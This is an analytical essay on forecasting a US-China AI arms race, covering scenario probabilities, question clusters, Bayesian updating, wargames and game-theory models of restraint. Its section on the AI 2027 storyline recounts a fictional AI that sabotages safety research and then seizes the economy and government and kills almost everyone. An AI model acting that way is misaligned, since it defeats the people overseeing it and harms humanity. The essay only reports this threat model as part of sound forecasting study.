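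The IPCC (2007) summarised the dispute that followed. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that without probabilities, users would choose scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Others on their side stressed how hard it is to assign reliable probabilities to social and economic trends after 2050, and said the IPCC report's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method for a 100-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted to pass review.

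Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, calls it "ridiculous" to consider an egalitarian world as likely as one dominated by greed and wealth. Schneider asked lecture audiences to compare a sustainable scenario with a fossil-fuel-intensive one. Of the thousands who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen thought the sustainable one more probable. Schneider also asked opponents why they were not all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid from hitting the Earth. They don't, because the odds are only about one in 100 million per year, so people already use probabilities to decide which dangers deserve attention.

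As Schneider had predicted, some researchers soon supplied their own probabilities. Wigley and Raper (2001) needed probabilities for the emissions scenarios, and because the original report gave none, they assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They estimated warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C between 1990 and 2100. Another team put the 90% limits at 1.1 and 4.5°C. Both ranges ended well below 5.8°C, the top of the IPCC's range.

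Neither side won outright. By 2007 researchers were increasingly publishing probabilities for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Probabilities for emissions remained contentious because, as the IPCC noted, every way of producing them required subjective judgements about how to weight different futures. A US-China race is more like emissions than climate sensitivity because it depends on human choices.

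The latest climate scenarios come closer to Schneider's position. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) judged the highest emissions levels in the previous set implausible because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new highest scenario is lower, although the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Calling a scenario implausible is a judgement about likelihood, even without a number. But one reason for that judgement was climate policy, which a forecaster in 2001 would have had to predict.

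### Readers who supply their own probabilities

The main objection to leaving out probabilities is that readers supply their own without saying so. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that people given high, middle and low scenarios often treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many scenario builders therefore provide an even number, so that there is no middle scenario. Most later analyses of the 40 emissions scenarios used only two or three of them. Readers can also overestimate the probability of an extreme scenario because it is vivid, or because they assume that experts would include it only if it were likely. A reader of Pavel and colleagues could easily overestimate the probability of "The AGI Coup" for these reasons.

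Scenario builders also judge likelihood, because they have to consider each future likely enough to be worth the work. Even the Government Office for Science says in its key findings that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030 and that the market for the most advanced AI should remain highly concentrated.

Planners can reply that readers with different private probabilities may still agree on what to do. In the invented example with eight joint scenarios, an open race has a 52% chance if US-China rivalry is severe and 15% if it is milder. A ministry that would begin costly preparations if the chance of a race exceeded 25% would need to know only whether the probability of severe rivalry is above about 27%. Officials who put that probability at 40% and 70% could agree to prepare, and publishing an official figure of 55% might start an argument without helping them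 decide.

This reply is persuasive when a threshold settles the decision, but it does not remove the need for probabilities. The ministry still relies on the 52% and 15% figures, which are judgements. Lempert and colleagues accept that their approach is in many respects more subjective than starting with probabilities, because decision-makers must choose which futures to remain vulnerable to. They also think starting with probabilities is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. A forecaster who only has to say whether an open race will begin by 2030 has no policy to hedge, so a robust strategy would not answer the question.

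## The case for putting a probability on each combination

A forecaster needs probabilities to judge whether an open race will begin by 2030, but forecasters are much better at predicting next year than 2030. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* that scenario planners and forecasters have opposite faults and should work together to get around this problem.

Scoblic and Tetlock think decision-makers need to know which future is most likely. A 2020 RAND report on Chinese strategy ended with four possible Chinas of 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock accept that a government could in principle find a strategy that suits all four, but they think that in practice a range from dominance to collapse makes it nearly impossible to act.

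Forecasters see too narrowly because their questions have to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer without asking what the question meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test. A question about whether a naval skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December passes, but the answer is not much use to someone planning for the next decade. Forecasters are also much less accurate about the more distant future. Tetlock's best volunteers scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, but even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away.

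Scoblic and Tetlock's solution is the question cluster, a set of short-term questions whose answers together show which scenario is approaching. For "Triumphant China" they suggest asking whether China will control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that China would seize Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once. That change alone should not persuade anyone that China will triumph, but if forecasts across the cluster moved the same way, the US government might reconsider its strategy.

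Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since at least the early 1960s, when American analysts listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede a Sino-Soviet attack. A question cluster improves on such a list because analysts who already believe in a scenario cannot reinterpret a precisely worded question to fit it, and because the probability of an event can rise before it happens, giving an earlier warning.

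However, a cluster's usefulness depends on how informative its questions are. China's economy had not grown by more than 10% since 2010, so a "no" to whether it would do so in 2023 would have revealed very little about which future for China was emerging. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a more systematic way of finding questions. They asked experts on AI risk to draw up branching sets of questions and measured how informative each question was.

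### Foretell's three worlds of 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of question clusters in 2020. Its Foretell project had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain in *Future Indices* why they wanted to know which scenarios were more likely. A policy that works in every scenario is the safest choice, but hedging takes resources. The more probable one scenario becomes, the less a government should spend on hedging against the others.

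The scenarios combined two variables, US-China tensions and the fortunes of the American AI industry.

| World in 2025 | Tensions | American AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic & Securitized | Higher | Weaker |
| Virtually Integrated | Lower | Stronger |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Higher | Stronger |
| No scenario written | Lower | Weaker |

*Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes each world in a paragraph. In Domestic & Securitized, the world economy has not recovered from the pandemic, the American and Chinese economies have separated almost completely, and defence money has replaced much of the private funding for AI. In Virtually Integrated, relations are calmer and technology companies hire remote staff all over the world. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, tensions rise while the AI industry flourishes and resists the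 government's security restrictions on trade and hiring.

The project gave two reasons for omitting the fourth world. In June 2020 Aiken and Page wrote that it would most likely result from an "AI winter", a slump in the field that would make AI less important to security. In October Page and colleagues wrote that experts had considered the combination unlikely. Only the second reason supports giving the fourth world a low probability, and neither supports leaving it out of a forecast.

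To judge which world was approaching, the team broke each one down into predictors, the trends that would come before it. "Increasing US-China tensions" was a predictor of two of the worlds. Nobody can observe tension directly, so the team chose metrics for it, including trade, visas, public opinion and military incidents. In CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), a scenario lies three to seven years ahead, while a metric covers the next three to 18 months, when forecasters are more accurate.

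Next the team showed the crowd each metric's past values and asked for a forecast. A computer also extended the past values forward, which gave a projection of where the metric would go if nothing changed. Page and colleagues called the gap between the two the trend departure. To compare dollars with visas, they divided the gap by the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the metric should fall if the old pattern continues:

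$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{projection}}{\text{size of the confidence interval}}$$

For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion, so the score was 142/156, or 0.9. The team counted this as positive because falling trade is a sign of rising tension. Actual trade in 2019 was only $109 billion below its projection, but earlier trade had been so steady that the interval was just $71 billion. The 2019 shortfall therefore scored 1.5 and was the bigger surprise.

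Finally, the team averaged the metrics for each predictor.

| Predictor | Scores of its metrics | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing US-China tensions | Less trade 0.9; fewer Chinese O visas (for extraordinary ability) 1.1; less favourable American views of China 0.5; more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0 | 0.6 |
| Increasing Defense Department investment in AI research | Contracts 0.4; grants 0 | 0.2 |
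| Increasing commercial investment in AI research | Big tech revenue 0.3; private fundraising 0.3; machine learning job postings 0 | 0.2 |
| Increasing skilled migration | Big tech H-1B visas (for skilled workers) −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Increasing remote tech economy | Remote software engineering jobs 5.2 | 5.2 |

The 0.6 for tensions is the simple average of four metrics' scores. Page and colleagues show that it rises to 0.8 if trade gets half the weight, airspace incursions a tenth, and the other two a fifth each. The 0.6 is not a probability, and it does not measure how tense relations are, because a metric that keeps worsening at the same rate as in past years scores zero.

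The team concluded from these scores that the two worlds with rising tensions were the most likely, and nearly equally likely. Commercial investment slightly favoured Tense Economic-Security Balance. Page and colleagues hoped that later questions, on globalisation and on friction between the Pentagon and the AI industry, would help show which of the two was more likely.

The team did not give the worlds probabilities, or even total scores. They could have averaged the predictors as they had the metrics, but they thought that with so few predictors, a second round of averaging would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting them. The published scores support this concern. If a predictor counts as negative when it points away from a world, the simple averages are 0.9 for Virtually Integrated, 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized. Virtually Integrated,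 which the team considered the least likely of the three, comes first entirely because of one metric, remote software jobs, which soared during the pandemic. Without that metric, it falls to last place.

Foretell showed that a crowd can track the variables behind a scenario set, but it did not show how to turn the results into a probability for each combination. The project later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where staff kept its method of breaking large questions into small ones. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) uses the term "recomposition" for putting the pieces back together, which may produce a dashboard, a written summary or an index. The programme scored 298 questions before it closed.

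### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, published a fuller procedure called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It has five steps and involves project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results.

1. The team agrees on the issue, the objectives, the period to cover and who has a stake in the answer.
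2. Experts write scenarios by one of the usual methods. They break these down into drivers, narrower sub-drivers and observable signals, then turn the signals into questions that events will settle.
3. The team arranges the questions on a "forecasting map", which links each one to its signal and driver and shows which questions matter most.
4. As forecasts come in, analysts feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, they re-examine the assumptions behind the scenarios and may break the issue down again.
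5. The team briefs policymakers on the revised scenarios and starts again, ideally in time with the government's own planning cycle.

The procedure selects questions better than Foretell does. In the second step, the team keeps questions with a high value of information, meaning those whose answers could change somebody's decision. Scenario planners already look for drivers that are both important and uncertain, and this step applies the same test to individual questions. The fourth step is also a useful safeguard, because a scenario set written in 2026 may rest on assumptions that are wrong by 2027.

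The hardest part is still deciding how much an answer should change a scenario's probability. For instance, trade might fall because of rivalry or because of a recession. A team that wants a probability for each combination has to state how likely trade would be to fall in each case.

### From eight combinations to one forecast

In the invented example with three stress variables, severe US-China rivalry has a probability of 50%, a regional crisis 20% and fractured US alliances 30%. The earlier table gave each of the eight joint scenarios its own chance of an open race. A forecaster who finds eight judgements too many can instead let the chance depend only on how many stresses are present. For example, the chance might be 10% with none, 20% with one, 40% with two and 80% with all three.

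If the variables are independent, as in the earlier table, the three scenarios with exactly one stress have probabilities of 28%, 7% and 12%, for a total of 47%. The other rows come from the same kind of sum.

| Stresses present | Probability | Chance of an open race | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 10% | 2.8 points |
| One | 47% | 20% | 9.4 points |
| Two | 22% | 40% | 8.8 points |
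| Three | 3% | 80% | 2.4 points |
| Total | 100% | | 23.4 points |

The forecast is 23.4%, before any correction for dependence between the variables. A forecaster who used only the average number of stresses, 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1, would get 20%, the chance of a race with one stress. The forecast from the combinations is higher because each extra stress doubles the chance of a race, so the combinations with two or three stresses raise the forecast more than the combination with none lowers it. This is a strong argument for working through the combinations when stresses reinforce one another.

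However, counting stresses treats a break with an ally as being as dangerous as severe rivalry with China. Few forecasters would agree with that, and those who disagree would do better to keep the eight separate judgements. The earlier table used the same probabilities for the eight scenarios and gave a 33.5% chance of a race. More than half of the ten-point difference comes from one scenario, severe rivalry with no crisis and intact alliances, where the chance of a race was 40% and is now 20%.

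A short-term question can then update the forecast. Suppose that the question is whether US-China trade will fall by more than 10% next year, and that the forecaster puts the chance of such a fall at 60% if severe rivalry is coming and 20% if it is not. If trade does fall that far, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of severe rivalry:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

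If it does not, the probability drops to 33%. If trade is relevant to a race only as a sign of rivalry, the forecast of an open race becomes 27.3% in the first case and 20.8% in the second.

These figures also illustrate the value of information. A ministry that will begin costly preparations once the chance of a race passes 25% should ask the trade question, because a "yes" would raise the forecast above that threshold. If the ministry's threshold were 40%, neither answer would change its decision, so the question would not be worth a forecaster's time.

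The forecast can be updated before the trade figures are published. The forecaster's initial numbers imply a 40% chance of a large fall in trade. If a crowd of forecasters raises this to 60%, the probability of severe rivalry rises to 58% and that of an open race to 24.7%. That is a small change for fairly big news, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock want a cluster of questions. The questions should also be varied, because if tariffs would cause the fall in trade, treating a question about tariffs as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice.

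The labour involved used to be a serious objection to this approach, since ten two-state variables produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that asking people to forecast that many branches would be crazy, but that using an AI system might only mean a slightly larger bill. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but a scenario table requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a race *if* alliances fracture. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems still trailed the top human forecasters on them. For now, AI can fill in all 1,024 rows cheaply, but the probabilities it assigns deserve less trust than its ordinary forecasts.

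### "Which is closest?" and "Will it come true?"

The probability of a scenario also depends heavily on how the forecaster words the question. Suppose the planner in the invented example keeps only two of the eight joint scenarios, the calm one with no stresses and the worst one with all three. One forecaster might estimate the chance that each scenario comes true exactly as described, while another estimates the chance that each gets more of the variables right than the other.

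| Scenario | Will it come true? | Which is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Calm (no stresses) | 28% | 75% |
| Worst (all three stresses) | 3% | 25% |
| Total | 31% | 100% |

The two forecasters agree about everything, but they give the worst scenario 3% and 25% because they are answering different questions. The 25% is the answer to "Which is closest?", so it also includes every future with two stresses. The answers to that question always add up to 100%, because some scenario must be the closest even if none is close. With the full grid of eight, the two questions have the same answers, since every future matches exactly one combination.

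Adding story details to a scenario widens the gap between the chance that it comes true in full and the chance that it is the closer match to what happens. The planner might add to the worst scenario that the regional crisis is a blockade and that Japan is the first ally to break away. If each detail has a 50% chance given everything before it, the chance that the whole description comes true falls from 3% to 0.75%. The scenario might still be the closer match in a quarter of possible futures.

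Mixing up the two questions distorts a forecast. A forecaster who multiplied the 25% and 75% by the chances of a race in the worst and calm scenarios (80% and 10%) would put the overall chance of a race at 27.5% instead of 23.4%. This is too high because it applies the 80% to every future that resembles the worst scenario. Most of those futures have only two stresses, and the average chance of a race across the whole group is about 45%.

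In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Respondents estimated what percentage of a future panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the real state of AI. On average, they put 23% on rapid progress and 28% on slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute reported the 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario.

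A critic objected that the institute had left out the words "best match". If progress fell short of all three descriptions, the slow scenario would still be the best match, so 28% is not the chance that the slow scenario comes true. The critic also thought the slow scenario required a great deal of progress, because on the critic's reading it has AI largely automating many kinds of work, from software engineering to writing novels. The critic suspected that this framing had affected the answers. Small changes in wording can greatly change such forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations.

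The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario is not a probability either. One respondent might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that the entire panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might be sure that the panel will split, with 23% choosing rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow. Both answer 23%, but the second sees no chance that rapid will be the panel's most popular choice.

A defender of the survey, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that the instructions told respondents to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, even if they disagreed with the descriptions. The defender argued that if many experts had considered the slow scenario too ambitious, they would have put far more than 28% on it. Other questions in the survey also allowed very low answers, so a strong wording effect should have made the answers to those questions inconsistent with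 the scenario answers. The critic responded that people could have used almost any result to dismiss the worry, and that only a differently worded survey could settle the question.

The critic was right about how to report the numbers. The institute promised to add the missing qualifier, and one of the survey's own forecasters admitted to having misread the question. The defender conceded that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped, but thought the inaccuracy was slight. The defender has the better argument about what the experts believed, because the 28% is evidence, though weak, that most of them did not think the slow scenario too ambitious. Readers can still use the survey to compare groups that answered the same question. Members of the public put 26% on rapid progress, a little more than the experts did.

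Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by offering "none of these" as an answer and defining when it applies. In the two-scenario example, if each scenario had to match on all three variables, that answer would receive 69%, and readers would see that the two scenarios together have only a 31% chance.

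## The case for tracing causes through storylines, games and models

Even a complete table with good probabilities doesn't show how any of its rows would lead to a race. In the invented example, the row with severe US-China rivalry, no regional crisis and intact alliances has a 40% chance of an open race, but the table doesn't include the reasons. Some researchers think the reasons are the most useful part of a forecast, and they look for them by writing detailed storylines, having people act out a crisis, or building mathematical models of the decision to race.

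Their main objection to a grid is that it leaves out the order of events. Suppose China steals the best American AI model. Washington might speed up AI development to restore its lead if the two governments are far from any agreement, but the theft might lead to stricter inspections if they have already agreed on inspections. Rivalry, regional tension and alliance cohesion could be the same in both cases, so the grid would put them in the same row.

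### A storyline with two endings

A theft of this kind is a turning point in *AI 2027*, a storyline that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field. In early 2027, when its AI systems are close to doing all of its coding, China steals one and is then only a few months behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff notice that their latest AI seems to be sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

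If the committee votes to carry on, the AI gradually takes control of the economy and the government, then kills almost everyone in 2030. If the committee votes to slow down, a few extra months are just enough to make the American AI safe. Conditions are the same in both versions until the vote, so a grid would put both endings in one joint scenario.

The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wanted a single concrete path because vague claims about the future are hard to check, and because writing out the whole story made them notice connections they had missed.

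Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the second ending in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team wanted to show what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They tried to write another ending with a longer slowdown, in case a few months were not enough, but could not find realistic geopolitics to support it. This is some evidence that a long pause would need several unlikely political steps, though a small team may have missed a realistic route.

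Choosing the most likely next step every time also leaves too few surprises in a story. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the likelier option would never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises.

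### How the story has held up

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first part of the story with what had happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
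| A company valuation of $500 billion in June | Reached in October |
| The leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

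Outsiders have also judged *AI 2027* fairly favorably. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the team's models and expected slower progress, found it far-fetched at first but thought a year later that many of its predictions were close to reality. Kokotajlo had also written a storyline in 2021, in which he predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the new storyline, describes the earlier one as resembling a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

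However, the 2025 predictions were mostly about products, test scores, money and computing power. The events that matter most for forecasting an arms race, such as China's nationalisation of AI research, the theft and the committee's vote, come in 2026 and 2027. A good record of predicting revenue is only weak evidence that the authors understand how a frightened government would behave.

### Can so many details all come true?

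In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the critic Gary Marcus considers the story a chain of longshots. He supposes that it needs eight things to happen and generously gives each a 5% chance. Multiplying them gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he calls "indistinguishable from zero".

The multiplication is valid only if the eight things are independent, which Marcus assumes for simplicity. But each step of a causal story is supposed to make the next more likely. If the first step had a 5% chance and each later step an 80% chance given the earlier ones (also invented figures), the whole chain would have about a 1% chance. That is still low, but it is more than 200 million times Marcus's figure.

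Lifland accepts that the exact story is very unlikely. He and his co-authors tried to choose the likeliest answer on the big questions, such as whether governments would get involved, and then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops. Any real future will also be full of improbable details. The conjunction rule limits the probability of this story but not of a race, which could begin without a theft, a leak or a committee.

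Marcus makes a better point about dates. Each step depends on the one before, so a delay anywhere pushes back everything after it. The authors' own grading implies a delay of roughly one to two and a half years. That delay is at the short end of the "years if not decades" that Marcus expected, and it doesn't change the order of events.

Like the critics of the arms-race label, Marcus worries that such stories help cause a real race. Vice President JD Vance has said he read this one.

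### Letting other people make the decisions

A storyline contains only the decisions its writers thought of. In a game, other people make the decisions, often in response to one another. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence comes from a structured interview with the three senior facilitators.

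Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was one of the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own governments, which split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Taiwan came up often but did not determine the outcome. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

In these games the race often led to the fighting, but in the grid of stress variables a regional crisis makes a race more likely. A forecaster who uses a crisis as an input therefore has to make sure that the crisis comes before the race.

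Players struggled to cooperate and usually managed it only when a government nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Deception was common even after players had signed agreements. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination. Over the four years, the facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict. They also came to see an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical, and became more willing to accept China "winning" if such an agreement was in place.

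RAND's Day After AGI exercises focus on a single crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which participants advise the US president. First they learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

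The participants' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought that the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

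All the participants faced the same intelligence reports and the same rival, so the three stress variables cannot explain why they disagreed. But the exercise does not prove that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggressive advice, because people who already favour a hard line may be more likely to believe in the advantage. A better test would be to give randomly chosen groups evidence that the advantage is small.

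### Why the share of games ending in war is not a probability

Suppose that 10 out of 40 games ended in war (an invented figure). Even if the games were a random sample of possible futures, that result would be compatible with a probability of war anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so 25% would be too precise an estimate.

Game outcomes are not a random sample of possible futures. Intelligence Rising starts from conditions that resemble a race, and it is meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures. A rule that makes sabotage easy would produce more wars in a game, but those wars would not be evidence of how easy sabotage really is. The players also differ from national leaders, since nobody dies if they choose badly and they may want an exciting game.

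Even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders, the 25% would be only the chance of war given a race. The first version of the invented example put the chance of an open race at 33.5%, so the chance of a race that leads to war would be about 8%. Games are better at revealing routes to war that nobody had considered than at measuring how often leaders would take them.

### The point at which restraint pays

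Formal models show exactly what would have to change for governments to stop racing. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a payoff of $A$, while the other gets $B$. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If at least one accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by $c$, which represents dangers such as losing control of AGI or a war between great powers.

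If the rival accelerates, a country does best by accelerating too, because it will pay the cost anyway. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating pays only if the better chance of being first is worth more than the cost. Restraint is therefore the better response to restraint when

$$c > (0.5-x)(A-B)$$

As an invented example, let $A$ be 100, $B$ be 20 and $x$ be 25%. The tipping point is then 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for one cost below that point and one above it.

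| Shared cost | The country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing its choice alone. Both can hold back and get 60 each, or both can accelerate and get 30 each.

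Passing the tipping point makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With a cost of 30, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. With a cost of 60, that threshold falls to one-third. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification, which can give each country reason to expect the other to hold back.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and stick to it over many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability $p$. Until it arrives, they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress: $C$ each if both hold back, and $F$ for a country that accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is then stable when

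$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < C-F$$

If the cost is 10, the term in square brackets is 10. $C$ then has to exceed $F$ by only about 1.1 if $p$ is 90%, but by 10 if $p$ is 50%. A truce that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse once AGI seems close.

These results depend on the model's assumption that the cost of danger is unrelated to the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the two go together. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also increase the risk of war. They conclude that the situation is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite, that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If Kreps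 is right, $c$ is smaller and the case for restraint is weaker.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a bleaker model, in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repetition helps, but in both models governments hold back only if they fear a shared disaster.

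### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs $K$. A winner that paused is always safe, while a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state should pause in response to a pause when

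$$K \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

Here $q$ is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the technology. The greater the uncertainty, the less a state gains by cutting corners. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage ($W$) | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
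|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $K$ above 1.6 | $K$ above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | $K$ above 0.8 | $K$ above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | $K$ above 0.8 | $K$ above 5.9 |

Below the first threshold both states race, and between the two thresholds the outcome depends on trust. Above the second, each state pauses whatever its rival does. This never happens in the model from Abraham and colleagues, because they assume that both states suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that the danger depends on the winner's own choice, so a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, everyone is safe. Roussel and colleagues' assumption suits a danger that comes from the finished AI, but not a war that breaks out during the race. It also requires the loser to stop when the winner finishes, and they acknowledge that a real loser might continue.

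Unequal states can instead get stuck with only the leader pausing. Suppose $W$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $K$ is 1, and the leader would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then does best to pause even if the other state races, while the other state does best to race. An American pause would therefore not necessarily lead China to pause.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see catastrophe as more harmful. They point to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. These are better evidence of what experts and the public think than of governments' lasting views, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves say there currently seems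 to be limited room for a moratorium.

### Using causes to fill in the table

Storylines, games and models can give a forecaster reasons for the chance of a race within each joint scenario. Take the 40% for severe rivalry without a crisis or fractured alliances. Suppose there is a 25% chance that both governments will come to think the shared danger is past the tipping point. If they do, the chance of a race is 10%, because they might still distrust each other. If they do not, it is 50%, because a government can be too slow or too short of chips to race even when it wants to. The result is the same 40%:

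$$0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

These figures are as invented as the original 40%, but they are easier to debate and revise. If an alarming accident raised the 25% to 50%, the chance of a race in that scenario would fall to 30%, and the scenario's contribution to the overall forecast would fall from 11.2 points to 8.4.

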